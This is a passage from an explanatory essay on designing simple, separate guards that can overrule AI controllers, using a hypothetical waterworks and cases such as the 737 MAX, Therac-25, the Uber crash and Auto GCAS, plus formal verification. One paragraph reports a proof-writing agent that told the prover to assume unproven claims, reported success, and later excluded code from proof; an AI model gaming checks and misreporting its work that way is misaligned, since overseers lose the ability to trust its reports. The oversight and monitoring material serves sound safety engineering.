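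Under an approval arrangement, the AI prepares a command and a person must accept it before it takes effect. This suits decisions that are infrequent and slow enough for someone to examine, such as taking a pump out of service for a week. It suits routine pumping less well, because few people could stay alert through so many safe commands. A controller that issued a command every 15 minutes would issue 35,040 a year, or about 17,500 safe commands for each of the two unsafe ones.

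Giving the AI direct control makes sense when commands are too frequent or urgent for a person to handle, or when nobody is on site at night. The agencies advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also want a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and thresholds for doing so. Designers should therefore let the AI issue a command directly only if they can state when it would be dangerous and something simpler than the AI can block it in those cases.

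The choice can differ between commands. We assume the waterworks' owners let the controller run the pumps directly, within the three constraints, and leave dosing to the existing equipment. Staff can see most pumping mistakes in the water level, but they might not notice a dosing mistake until someone tested the water.

The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their main concern is that a model may present false information convincingly. Developers also usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Models have improved since the guidance appeared, so frequent errors are now a weaker argument against using them. But a safety decision needs a limit on how often it will be wrong, and a better average score does not establish that limit. The warning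 does not rule out using a language model to summarise maintenance records or suggest hazards for people to examine.

### Changing the concept so that checking is possible

When no simple device could recognise a dangerous command, designers do better to change where or how the system will operate. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus. On a public road it has to recognise pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and a guard that checked its decisions would have to recognise them too, probably with another AI component. On its own isolated track, the bus doesn't need such sophisticated perception. They make a similar point about confining an unmanned aircraft to a fixed block of airspace, because conventional navigation equipment can detect whether it is inside.

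The bus is less useful on its own track, and the track takes up land and costs money. The safety argument also depends on keeping people off the track, so the fence becomes safety equipment that someone has to inspect. These drawbacks are still worth accepting if the alternative is a guard as hard to trust as the bus.

Some permitted conditions are harder to check than others. The National Academies describe a driving system that may operate only on freeways, by day and in good weather. A satellite receiver can help confirm that the vehicle is on a freeway, but detecting fog may take a learned vision system that makes its own errors. Designers can avoid some of these errors by choosing conditions that a clock or a level switch can check.

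A waterworks that is still being designed has several such options. Its designers could add an overflow channel that carries the full 0.5 m³/s safely to a river, which would remove the flood hazard whatever the controller did. They could also write a dozen pumping schedules, check each one against the dosing equipment, and let the AI choose only among them. This would save less money than letting the AI set any flow at any moment, but the designers wouldn't have to predict every command it might give. The owners in our example already have their reservoir and want the larger savings, so they need guards.

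### How a function on the 737 MAX outgrew its analysis

The software behind two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX contained no AI, but Boeing's decisions about what the software was allowed to do are a warning for designers who use AI. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to bring the nose down.

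In the original design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the g-force were both high. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. MCAS now depended on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing had given the US aviation regulator still showed the 0.6-degree limit.

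Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". That rating assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within a few seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault that could cause it, so the test pilots did not face the other warnings that a false reading sets off. A congressional investigation found that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the outcome catastrophic.

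On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, a sensor gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS kept pushing the nose down after the pilots raised it, until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots' manual had not described MCAS. In March 2019, another false reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft model worldwide. In the redesigned version, MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once for each high reading.

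Bloomfield and Rushby call the crashes an egregious case of engineers failing to deal with the hazards of a single sensor fault. An ordinary failure-by-failure analysis can find a faulty sensor, so Boeing did not need STPA to identify that cause. STPA might have helped more with the consequences. It treats pilots as controllers too, so analysts must ask what information the pilots would have while several alarms sounded. Analysts also ask whether a command could continue too long, which could lead them to the repeated activations.

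The increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees should have prompted a review of the whole analysis, including the assumption about the pilots. Owners of AI components will also be tempted to give more authority to a controller that has performed well with a little. If the waterworks later let its controller set the disinfectant dose, the years of safe pumping would be poor evidence that it could do this safely.

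Engineers often add that safety changes cost more the later they come. Leveson and Thomas mention the costly rework that early analysis avoids, and *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) refers to expensive retrofitting, but neither gives figures. The 737 MAX is consistent with the claim, but it doesn't show how much more a late change costs, because Boeing's losses of many billions of dollars included compensation and lost business as well as the redesign. The claim is most convincing for physical changes. Adding an overflow channel to a drawing of the waterworks takes a few hours of design work, while adding it to the finished reservoir could mean draining the tank and finding the town another source of water.

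## Keeping the part that must be trusted small and separate

After major surgery, some patients give themselves painkillers by pressing a button on a pump when the pain is severe. The pump delivers a drug such as morphine, which can kill in large amounts. The computer scientist Lui Sha uses this pump as an example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) because its operator, the patient, is a component that nobody can verify. The hospital doesn't have to predict when the patient will press the button, as long as a simple, separate mechanism limits the total dose.

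Designers can treat a learned controller the same way. They make the system's safety depend on a part small enough for people to understand, and then make sure that nothing else can interfere with that part.

### Separating protection from control

Control equipment runs a process, while protection equipment acts only to prevent harm. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers usually keep the two apart so that as little of the system as possible needs the most demanding checks. Engineers also shield the protective part from the rest, which is called partitioning. Without it, a faulty program for forecasting electricity prices could use up the memory or processor time that the protection needs.

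Sha sets three conditions for the simple part. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt it, it must always run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers assumed could occur.

The simplest way to meet the first two conditions is to give the AI its own computer. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, instead put both parts on one chip under a hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. One virtual machine ran the AI under an ordinary operating system, and the other handled the sensors and motors and ran a simple backup controller, along with the monitor that determined when to use it. They isolated the AI partly because its software relies on large amounts of third-party code that attackers can target, and because its response times vary widely. In tests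 on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, the arrangement coped with the AI's unsafe behaviour.

Sharing a chip saves space, weight and power, which matters much more in a drone than in a pump house. But engineers must then trust the hypervisor too, and both parts depend on the same chip. For a waterworks, a separate industrial controller seems the better choice.

Two computers can still interfere with each other through their connections. A data diode is a link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software fault can send anything back along it. The protective side can use these links to pass readings to the AI and to the office. But an AI that runs pumps must send something back. Designers can restrict this to a single value in a fixed format, such as a requested flow, and give the AI no way to change the protective side's program, settings or readings.

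The protective side also needs its own way of measuring each hazard and of reaching a safe state. If it took the water level from the AI's computer, a fault in that computer could disable both control and protection. If it could stop the pumps only by sending a request to the AI, it could not stop them when the AI failed to act on that request.

### The dividing line at the waterworks

The learned controller is on one side of the line, on its own computer, with its electricity prices, demand records and connection to the office network. It sends one number across the line, a requested flow between 0 and 0.5 m³/s.

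A small industrial controller on the other side has its own level sensor and flow meter, and it checks each request before passing it to the pumps. It also operates a contactor, a heavy-duty switch in the pumps' power supply. The contactor can cut the power in one of the scenarios from the hazard analysis, in which a jammed switch kept the pumps running after a correct command to stop.

The protective side must be able to start the pumps too, because an AI that left them off could empty the reservoir. It does this through a fallback controller, which is simple and well understood and takes over when the guard rejects the AI's commands. The dosing equipment stays on the protective side and sets the dose from the flow meter there.

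To change the protective program, engineers have to go to the pump house and plug in a cable. This is inconvenient, but with a remote connection, anyone who can reach the office network could introduce faults.

The part that people must trust is now much smaller. It includes a program of perhaps 200 lines, the sensor, the flow meter, the contactor, the power supply and, when the hazard is too little water, the pumps. It also includes the engineers' belief that only the pumps can fill the reservoir. Two people could read the program in a day, but checking that belief means walking round the site and looking at old drawings.

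### Sha's formula

Sha made the economic case for a simple core in a 2001 article. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on his own, starts from three postulates. Complexity breeds bugs, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every budget is finite. A formula that fits the first two is

R = e^(−kCt/E)

where R is the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it, and k is a constant that sets the scale. Doubling the complexity doubles the failure rate, and doubling the effort halves it.

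Suppose that spending the whole budget on one complex controller makes kCt/E equal to 0.1 over a year. The controller then has an e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, chance of running for the year without failure. If the owners instead split the budget equally among three complex versions that vote, each gets a third of the effort, so kCt/E triples to 0.3 and each version's chance falls to r = 74.1%. The system works if at least two versions do, and the probability of that is 3r² − 2r³, or 83.3%, even if the versions fail independently.

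Suppose the owners spend two-thirds of the budget on a core with a tenth of the complexity and the remaining third on one complex controller. The core's exponent is 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ ⅔ = 0.015, which gives 98.5%.

| How the owners spend the budget | Chance of a year without failure |
|---|---|
| One complex controller | 90.5% |
| Three complex controllers that vote | 83.3% |
| Simple core, plus one complex controller | 98.5% for the core, 74.1% for the complex controller |

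The core keeps the system safe but does not provide the full service. When the complex controller fails, the town still gets its water, but the pumps may run when electricity is expensive. Sha describes a similar division in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years.

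The formula is convenient and fits the postulates, but Sha did not derive it from project records. It treats complexity as a single number, assumes that failures occur at a constant rate, and uses the same k for both kinds of program. The comparison also assumes that the core can prevent harm whatever the complex controller does, and the designers have to make that true.

Whether voting helps also depends on how reliable a single version is to begin with. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (Pike, 2009) reports Sha's finding that one well-made version almost always beats three that share the same budget. But under this formula, three independent versions win once a single full-budget version has less than about a 4% chance of failing, and critical systems usually need to be better than that. The case against voting therefore relies heavily on doubts about whether the versions are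 independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the benefit of voting depends entirely on that independence.

The simple core does well even if we assume that failures are independent. If the single version had only a 1% chance of failing, three voting versions would have a 0.26% chance. Harm would require both the core and the complex controller to fail, and the probability of that would be about 0.004%.

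### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces how the machine's manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), came to rely on software for safety.

AECL and a French partner had built the earlier Therac-20 around a machine that could work without a computer, and its software mainly added convenience. Independent circuits monitored the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded against unsafe operation. When AECL designed the Therac-25, it gave more of the safety work to the software and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection.

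A single programmer had written the software over several years, reusing parts of an older program. Its tasks shared memory without proper coordination, so the result could depend on which task ran first. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, with no justification.

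AECL remained confident after the first accidents. In February 1986 it told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. By then a patient in Georgia had sued the company, and a clinic in Ontario had reported an overdose. Canadian radiation officials had asked for additional hardware interlocks in November 1985, before four of the six overdoses.

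After the Therac-25 accidents, users learned that the Therac-20's software had related faults. These faults had injured nobody because the Therac-20 still had hardware interlocks. Its years of safe treatment were therefore good evidence that the interlocks worked, but very poor evidence that the software was safe. The owners of a guarded AI component could easily make the same mistake of removing a guard because there have been no accidents.

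AECL eventually added a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner call it an independent safety mechanism against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. The circuit doesn't need to identify which error has occurred.

They warn against blaming the accidents on a single cause. They also note that coding errors were an unusual cause, since most computer-related accidents came from errors in the software's requirements. An independent interlock protects against requirements errors only if its own designers understood the hazard. The interlock may also be less independent than it looks. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Owners who believe they have a hardware guard should trace its wiring to the switch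 to check that it doesn't depend on software.

### Whether the AI deserves any credit

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two ways of arguing that a system containing AI is safe. Under the "dependability" perspective, in its pure form, the argument relies only on the equipment around the AI component. Under the "trustworthiness" perspective, developers try to assure the component itself through careful training, testing and internal restrictions, and use the results as evidence that the system is safe. Most real projects would fall somewhere between the two.

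The best reason to give the AI no credit in the safety argument is that any credit is hard to justify. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues want to assure learned components, but in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) they concede that traditional verification already struggles with programs of several thousand lines, while modern networks have millions or billions of neurons. They also think failures in learned models are too easy to find for anyone to hope for a perfect one. The National Academies report adds that it is unclear how one would even specify that an image contains a car. A guard avoids these problems if it can work from simple measurements. Its owners can also switch to a newer AI model without rebuilding the whole safety argument, provided the hazards and possible commands stay the same.

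The best reason to give the AI some credit is that many guards cannot detect the hazard without AI. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or other, and never correctly predicted her path. Even a flawless braking rule would not have saved her if it had relied on that software's output.

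Simpler sensing has its own gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at intersections. A car with better perception could notice danger earlier and brake less abruptly, but someone would then have to establish how good that perception is.

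Bensalem and colleagues propose a statistical guarantee. They add up the probabilities of encountering, in use, each input that a network gets wrong. If the network gets one input in 10,000 wrong, the component's probability of failure on demand (its chance of failing when called upon) is 10⁻⁴. Engineers can use this number in an analysis of the whole system, and Bensalem and colleagues also recommend doing such an analysis. The number is only as accurate as the estimate of what the network will encounter, and it can become wrong when conditions change.

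The two perspectives conflict less than they seem to, because whether a guard can work without AI depends on what it has to perceive. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guards need no AI and engineers can assure them by conventional methods. The waterworks can meet this standard for overflow with a level sensor, but a car in city traffic cannot yet meet it for every hazard.

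Even at the waterworks, an engineer can easily give the AI credit without noticing. The engineer might estimate how often accidents will happen by multiplying two unsafe commands a year by the chance that the guard fails. This estimate is valid only if the AI does not start giving two unsafe commands a day. An owner who gives the AI no credit has to ask whether the guard could cope with that rate too.

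### What a computer-checked proof leaves to trust

Formal verification is a different way to trust software that is too complicated to read. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A person or a machine then constructs a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input. Another program, called a proof checker, examines each step of the proof.

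Until recently, this was rare because it took so much work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, a small operating system core with 8,700 lines of code. Proving it correct took 20 person-years, or about half a person-day per line of code, and 200,000 lines of proof. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), AI models crossed a threshold in their ability to write formal proofs in late 2025. They suit the work because a wrong proof does no harm if the checker rejects it.

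Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich at MIT used AI agents to help verify xv6, an operating system core of 6,657 lines. The project took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). If both had worked on it every day, the effort would be about 0.03 person-days per line of xv6, a sixteenth of the figure for seL4. The comparison is rough, because the two projects proved different things. The researchers designed the overall approach themselves and wrote prompts about three times as long as their paper.

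They did not have to read the 1.6 million lines, but they still had to trust the checker, their model of the hardware and the wording of the theorem. During the work they found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the existing formal model of the processor. If the bug in the model had gone unnoticed, a proof could have passed every check and still been wrong about a real chip.

The wording matters just as much. One of their theorems covers a user typing a command to print "hello world". It guarantees that the system will print nothing else, apart from certain error messages, but not that it will print anything. A guard at the waterworks could satisfy a similar theorem about overflow by keeping the pumps off permanently.

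*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an error that proofs missed because the specification was incomplete. AI agents wrote and verified a collection of security software, and the proof tool confirmed 49,280 separate claims. One program, which set up encrypted connections between computers, passed every proof and completed its opening exchange with an independent program, but the first encrypted message failed. The agent had swapped two fields in the key calculation, and the specification did not include their order. For most of the collection, the proofs showed only that the programs would not crash or misuse memory.

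Philipp estimates that the agents reduced the human supervision needed by a factor of 20 to 40. The estimate comes from a single comparison, in which a junior developer needed about six weeks for a similar program and the agents' supervisor needed about six hours. One agent also cheated when it couldn't prove some claims, by telling the proof tool to assume them and then reporting success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded parts of the code from the proof instead.

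Developers can make such evasions harder. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a system that protects the specification, records every remaining assumption, and uses verified checkers to examine the results of automated solvers. Faults can still remain in anything the proof doesn't cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested a verified compression program with many unusual inputs and found a memory error in the software that ran it.

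With a proof, people therefore don't need to understand how a program works, but they still need to understand what it ought to do. Sha counted a verified program as having no remaining complexity, which understates the complexity if the specification is long or obscure. For the waterworks' guard, the specification could require the contactor to open within one second after the protective sensor's reading reaches a set level. Anyone on the staff could read that, and an AI could write both the program and the proof. The staff would still have to check whether the sensor reads accurately.

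When proofs take little work, designers could also verify the hypervisor or operating system beneath the guard, which few waterworks could have considered when it took as much work as seL4's proof. The trusted part could then contain far more code and still count as small, as long as the specification, the model and the list of assumptions stay short enough for people to examine.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

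*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach from programs to their effects on the world. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that others can check without needing an explanation of how the AI itself works.

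"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models from level 0, where there is no world model, to level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world. A learned simulator that nobody can interpret is only level 1, and a model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited is level 3. The paper grades specifications on a similar scale, where a hand-written rule about one limited property is level 3 and level 7 would capture everything that people might want in every context.

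Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately by arguing that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and ε of one in a million, this bound falls to about 92% after a day and practically zero after a year. The system might do much better than the bound, but the proof would not show it. A 99% guarantee for a year would require ε to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

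They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out dangerous plans, this would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because people who need to inspect a world model may not be able to use one that is inside an AI. Their best reply is that every safety argument relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are at least written down.

Since Bloomfield and Rushby called such proposals speculative, AI has made proofs much easier to produce. That helps with the verifier, but the world model and the specification still have to be written and checked. Plants with simple physics are the most promising place to start. The waterworks' engineers can describe in one line how the reservoir fills. The learned controller may even be small enough for them to prove something about it directly. A network gets harder to verify as its size and the number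 of inputs that can vary increase, and this one might have only three such inputs. The right dose of disinfectant would be much harder to model.

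## Building a guard that can overrule the AI

The waterworks' protective controller has its own level sensor, flow meter and contactor, none of which the AI can access, but its designers still have to decide when it should overrule the AI. The reservoir will overflow if the protective controller acts too late, but if it acts too readily, the owners will lose the savings they bought the AI for, and someone will eventually be tempted to disconnect the protective controller.

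### The Simplex design

Many guards descend from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s so that engineers could try a new controller on running equipment without endangering it. The untrusted controller does the work for as long as a monitor allows it, and a simple fallback controller stands by. At the waterworks, one cycle goes like this:

1. The AI component requests a flow, say 0.4 m³/s.
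2. The monitor reads the water level from its own sensor. It works out whether the fallback controller could still prevent a flood if the pumps followed this request until the next check.
3. If so, the request goes to the pumps.
4. If not, the monitor blocks the request and the fallback controller takes over.
5. When the level is well clear of danger again, the monitor lets the AI resume.

None of these steps depends on how the AI chose its request. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) describe this as separating capability from authority. However capable the AI is, it controls the machinery only while the monitor's conditions hold.

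The waterworks' fallback controller starts the pumps when the reservoir level drops to 3.00 m and stops them at 4.40 m. It ignores electricity prices and raises the flow slowly enough for the dosing equipment to keep up. If it takes over when the reservoir is nearly full, it shuts off the inflow.

### How late the guard can act

A state is recoverable if the fallback controller, taking over immediately, can still keep the system out of every hazard. The guard must act while the system is still in a recoverable state, so it may have to act long before anything looks wrong.

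The fallback controller can cut the pumps' power in a second, but water can keep flowing through a stopped pump, so the controller also closes a valve in the inlet pipe. The valve has to close slowly because stopping a large flow suddenly can damage the pipe. Suppose the inflow takes up to 180 seconds to stop after the water reaches the guard's trip level. In the worst case, water keeps arriving at the full 0.5 m³/s throughout and nobody draws any. The level then rises by 1 mm a second, or 0.18 m in all.

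The edge of the recoverable states at full inflow is therefore 5.00 − 0.18 = 4.82 m. At 4.85 m the water is still 15 cm below the overflow, but in the worst case the fallback controller can no longer prevent a flood. The sensor may also read up to 0.05 m too low, so the guard has to trip when the reading reaches

5.00 − 0.18 − 0.05 = 4.77 m

A slower valve forces the guard to trip earlier and leaves more of the reservoir unused.

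| Time to detect and close | Rise at full inflow | Trip level | Storage above the trip level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 0.06 m | 4.89 m | 55 m³ |
| 180 s | 0.18 m | 4.77 m | 115 m³ |
| 300 s | 0.30 m | 4.65 m | 175 m³ |
| 600 s | 0.60 m | 4.35 m | 325 m³ |

With the slowest valve, a controller that tended to fill the reservoir to 4.70 m on nights when electricity is cheap would trip the guard every time. A valve that slows down with age is more dangerous because the trip level stays the same, so someone has to time the valve now and then. If the valve came to take 300 seconds to close and the guard still tripped at 4.77 m, water could spill for two minutes, losing 60 m³.

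For high water, the edge also depends on the flow. At half flow the water rises only 0.09 m while the valve closes, so the reservoir is recoverable up to 4.91 m. A guard could use this to trip later, but it would then depend on the flow meter as well as the level sensor. For low water, the edge also depends on the time of day. The reservoir needs 1.44 m of usable water when the morning peak begins. If the town draws 0.1 m³/s before dawn, full pumping raises the level by 0.8 mm a second, so an empty reservoir is just recoverable half an hour before the peak. Fifteen minutes before the peak, it must already hold 0.72 m.

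### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

Engineers can work out the reservoir's recoverable states on paper, but this is harder for most machines. Nesti and colleagues, whose hypervisor kept the AI apart from the safety software, tested their monitor on a rod hinged to the end of a rotating arm. A motor has to keep the rod upright. Four numbers describe the state: the angles of the rod and the arm, and how fast each is turning. A small neural network balanced the rod, and the fallback controller used a standard formula that multiplies each of the four numbers by a constant.

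Nobody can write down the exact set of recoverable states for this pendulum, so the researchers fitted an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere, here in four dimensions) that should lie inside that set. They calculated an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the ellipsoid's surface. The monitor checked the index every 2 milliseconds. It switched to the fallback controller when the index reached 1, and it let the network resume only once the index had fallen to 0.1. When someone gave the pendulum a strong push, the network drove it towards falling over. The monitor switched to the fallback controller, which restored the balance, and the network then took over again.

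The researchers sampled the ellipsoid's surface while varying the model's physical parameters by 5%, and found no point from which the fallback controller failed. They admit that sampling cannot rule one out. Their monitor checked only where the pendulum was, not where the next command would take it, so one bad command could in principle have carried it past the ellipsoid's edge between checks. This never happened in their experiments, and they accepted the risk because the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true set of states from which the fallback controller could recover.

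Their rover drove along a 20-metre course of corridors, using a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The guard defined three zones around the vehicle. An obstacle in the outermost zone limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, one in the middle zone limited it to 1 m/s, and one in the innermost zone stopped the rover until a person released it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard triggered a stop within one lidar cycle, a tenth of a second. They also simulated an attack that doubled the speeds the network requested. The guard limited the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course.

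These are single demonstrations, so they give no failure rate. The zones at the rover's sides also have a weakness. Larger zones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide, so the researchers kept them small. They argued that this was safe because the network could never command more than 1 m/s. The simulated attack removed that limit. The rover still got through, but part of its safety argument had depended on the AI staying slow.

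### Correcting a command instead of taking over

Switching is abrupt. A guard can also change an unsafe command into the nearest safe one and leave the AI in charge, which engineers call filtering or shielding. One common way to design such a filter is the control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive inside the permitted region and zero at its edge. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

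dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, *h* is large and the system may approach quickly. As *h* shrinks, so does the permitted speed of approach, and at the edge it is zero. If every command satisfies the condition, *h* never becomes negative.

For the reservoir, suppose the owners set a ceiling of 4.50 m, the highest level in the controller's training records. Then h = 4.50 − L, where L is the level in metres. The level changes at a rate of (q − d) ÷ 500, where q is the inflow and d is what the town draws, both in m³/s. Putting this into the condition gives

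q ≤ d + 500α(4.50 − L)

With α = 0.002 per second, 500α equals 1. If the guard has no meter on the outflow, it can assume the worst case, d = 0, and the rule becomes q ≤ 4.50 − L. The AI may then use full flow up to a level of 4.00 m, half flow at 4.25 m, 0.1 m³/s at 4.40 m and none at 4.50 m. If the AI requests less than the limit, the filter passes the request through unchanged. When a system has several controls, the computer solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the permitted command closest to the AI's request.

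Assuming d = 0 leaves some storage unused. When the town draws 0.3 m³/s, the level can't settle higher than 4.20 m, because above that level the rule limits inflow to less than 0.3 m³/s. An α ten times larger would permit full flow up to 4.45 m. At that flow, the water would reach the ceiling in 50 seconds, so pumps that needed a minute to slow down would overshoot.

A filter can also enforce the constraint on disinfectant. If tests showed that the dosing equipment could follow a rise of 0.1 m³/s per minute, the filter would turn the AI's jump from idle to full flow into a five-minute ramp. Switching to the fallback controller would be a clumsy response, because the only problem with the command is that it raises the flow too quickly.

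But a filter can't help if the pumps keep running after a command to stop. Its guarantee also covers only what the formula describes, so it could fail if the formula left out an inflow. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with filtering for small violations and switching for serious ones. At the waterworks, the filter would keep the water below 4.50 m on ordinary nights, and the trip at 4.77 m would remain as a backup in case something breaks. The guard should also record each correction, or the staff could go for months without learning that the AI keeps issuing excessive commands.

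### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have flown with a guard of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, since 2014. It overrules the pilot, who may have fainted in a tight turn or be concentrating on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the system continually predicts the aircraft's path from navigation data and the aircraft's known performance, and compares the path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

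Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to undamaged aircraft hitting the ground. DefenceTalk reports 34 such accidents and 24 deaths between 1992 and 2004. Lockheed Martin credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the difference may only reflect when each was written. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that one survivor, a trainee who had lost consciousness, later met the engineers who had tested the system.

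Each rescue is convincing, because an unconscious pilot could not have pulled up. But we can't tell from the rescues how often the system failed to act or pulled up needlessly. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of these fatal crashes, but the laboratory helped develop it, and the figure is a claim about what the system can do rather than a count of actual outcomes.

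Mountains don't move, so the guard can rely on satellite positioning and a stored map without having to recognise anything. Designers of road vehicles lack this advantage. However, the guard would not react to an obstacle missing from the map.

### When the guard has to recognise what is in front of it

A map cannot show who is about to cross a street. The Uber car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and none of them failed. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed how the car's software interpreted her as she crossed.

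| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
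| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions. It then had no data for calculating her movement, even though the sensors had followed her for more than four seconds. When it kept a classification long enough to predict a path, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. It could have predicted that she would cross in the middle of the block only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

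The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The human operator was supposed to step in, but she had been looking down at her phone, and the software gave her no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid a collision, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make one less severe. The car began to slow gently, sounded an alert and hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision avoidance did not intervene because it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

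The car had room to stop. Based on the speeds the NTSB lists, it was about 50 m away 2.6 seconds before impact. At the hardest braking Uber's software allowed, it needed about 28 m to stop once the brakes were fully on, or about 42 m if braking built up as gradually as the software required. A guard that used the software's predicted paths would not have braked at that point, but one that ignored the software's labels and tracked only the positions of solid objects could have detected the pedestrian moving steadily towards the car's lane.

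After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as allowed even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is Uber's estimate of how its own software would have handled an accident it already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

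On a road, a guard without AI would brake too crudely and too often, but nobody can assure a guard that uses learned perception, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using both. In their example, the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A second AI system, concerned only with safety, detects an unknown obstruction and changes lanes in good time. If both systems are wrong, a conventional guard brakes hard. The safety argument rests on this conventional guard alone. The second AI system is meant to keep hard braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate.

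It is still unclear whether a conventional guard can detect every hazard on a street. One argument for such a guard is that it needs only a few responses, because a car can do little except brake or swerve in the last second before a crash. Someone would still have to show that the guard always picks the right response.

### Checking the inputs

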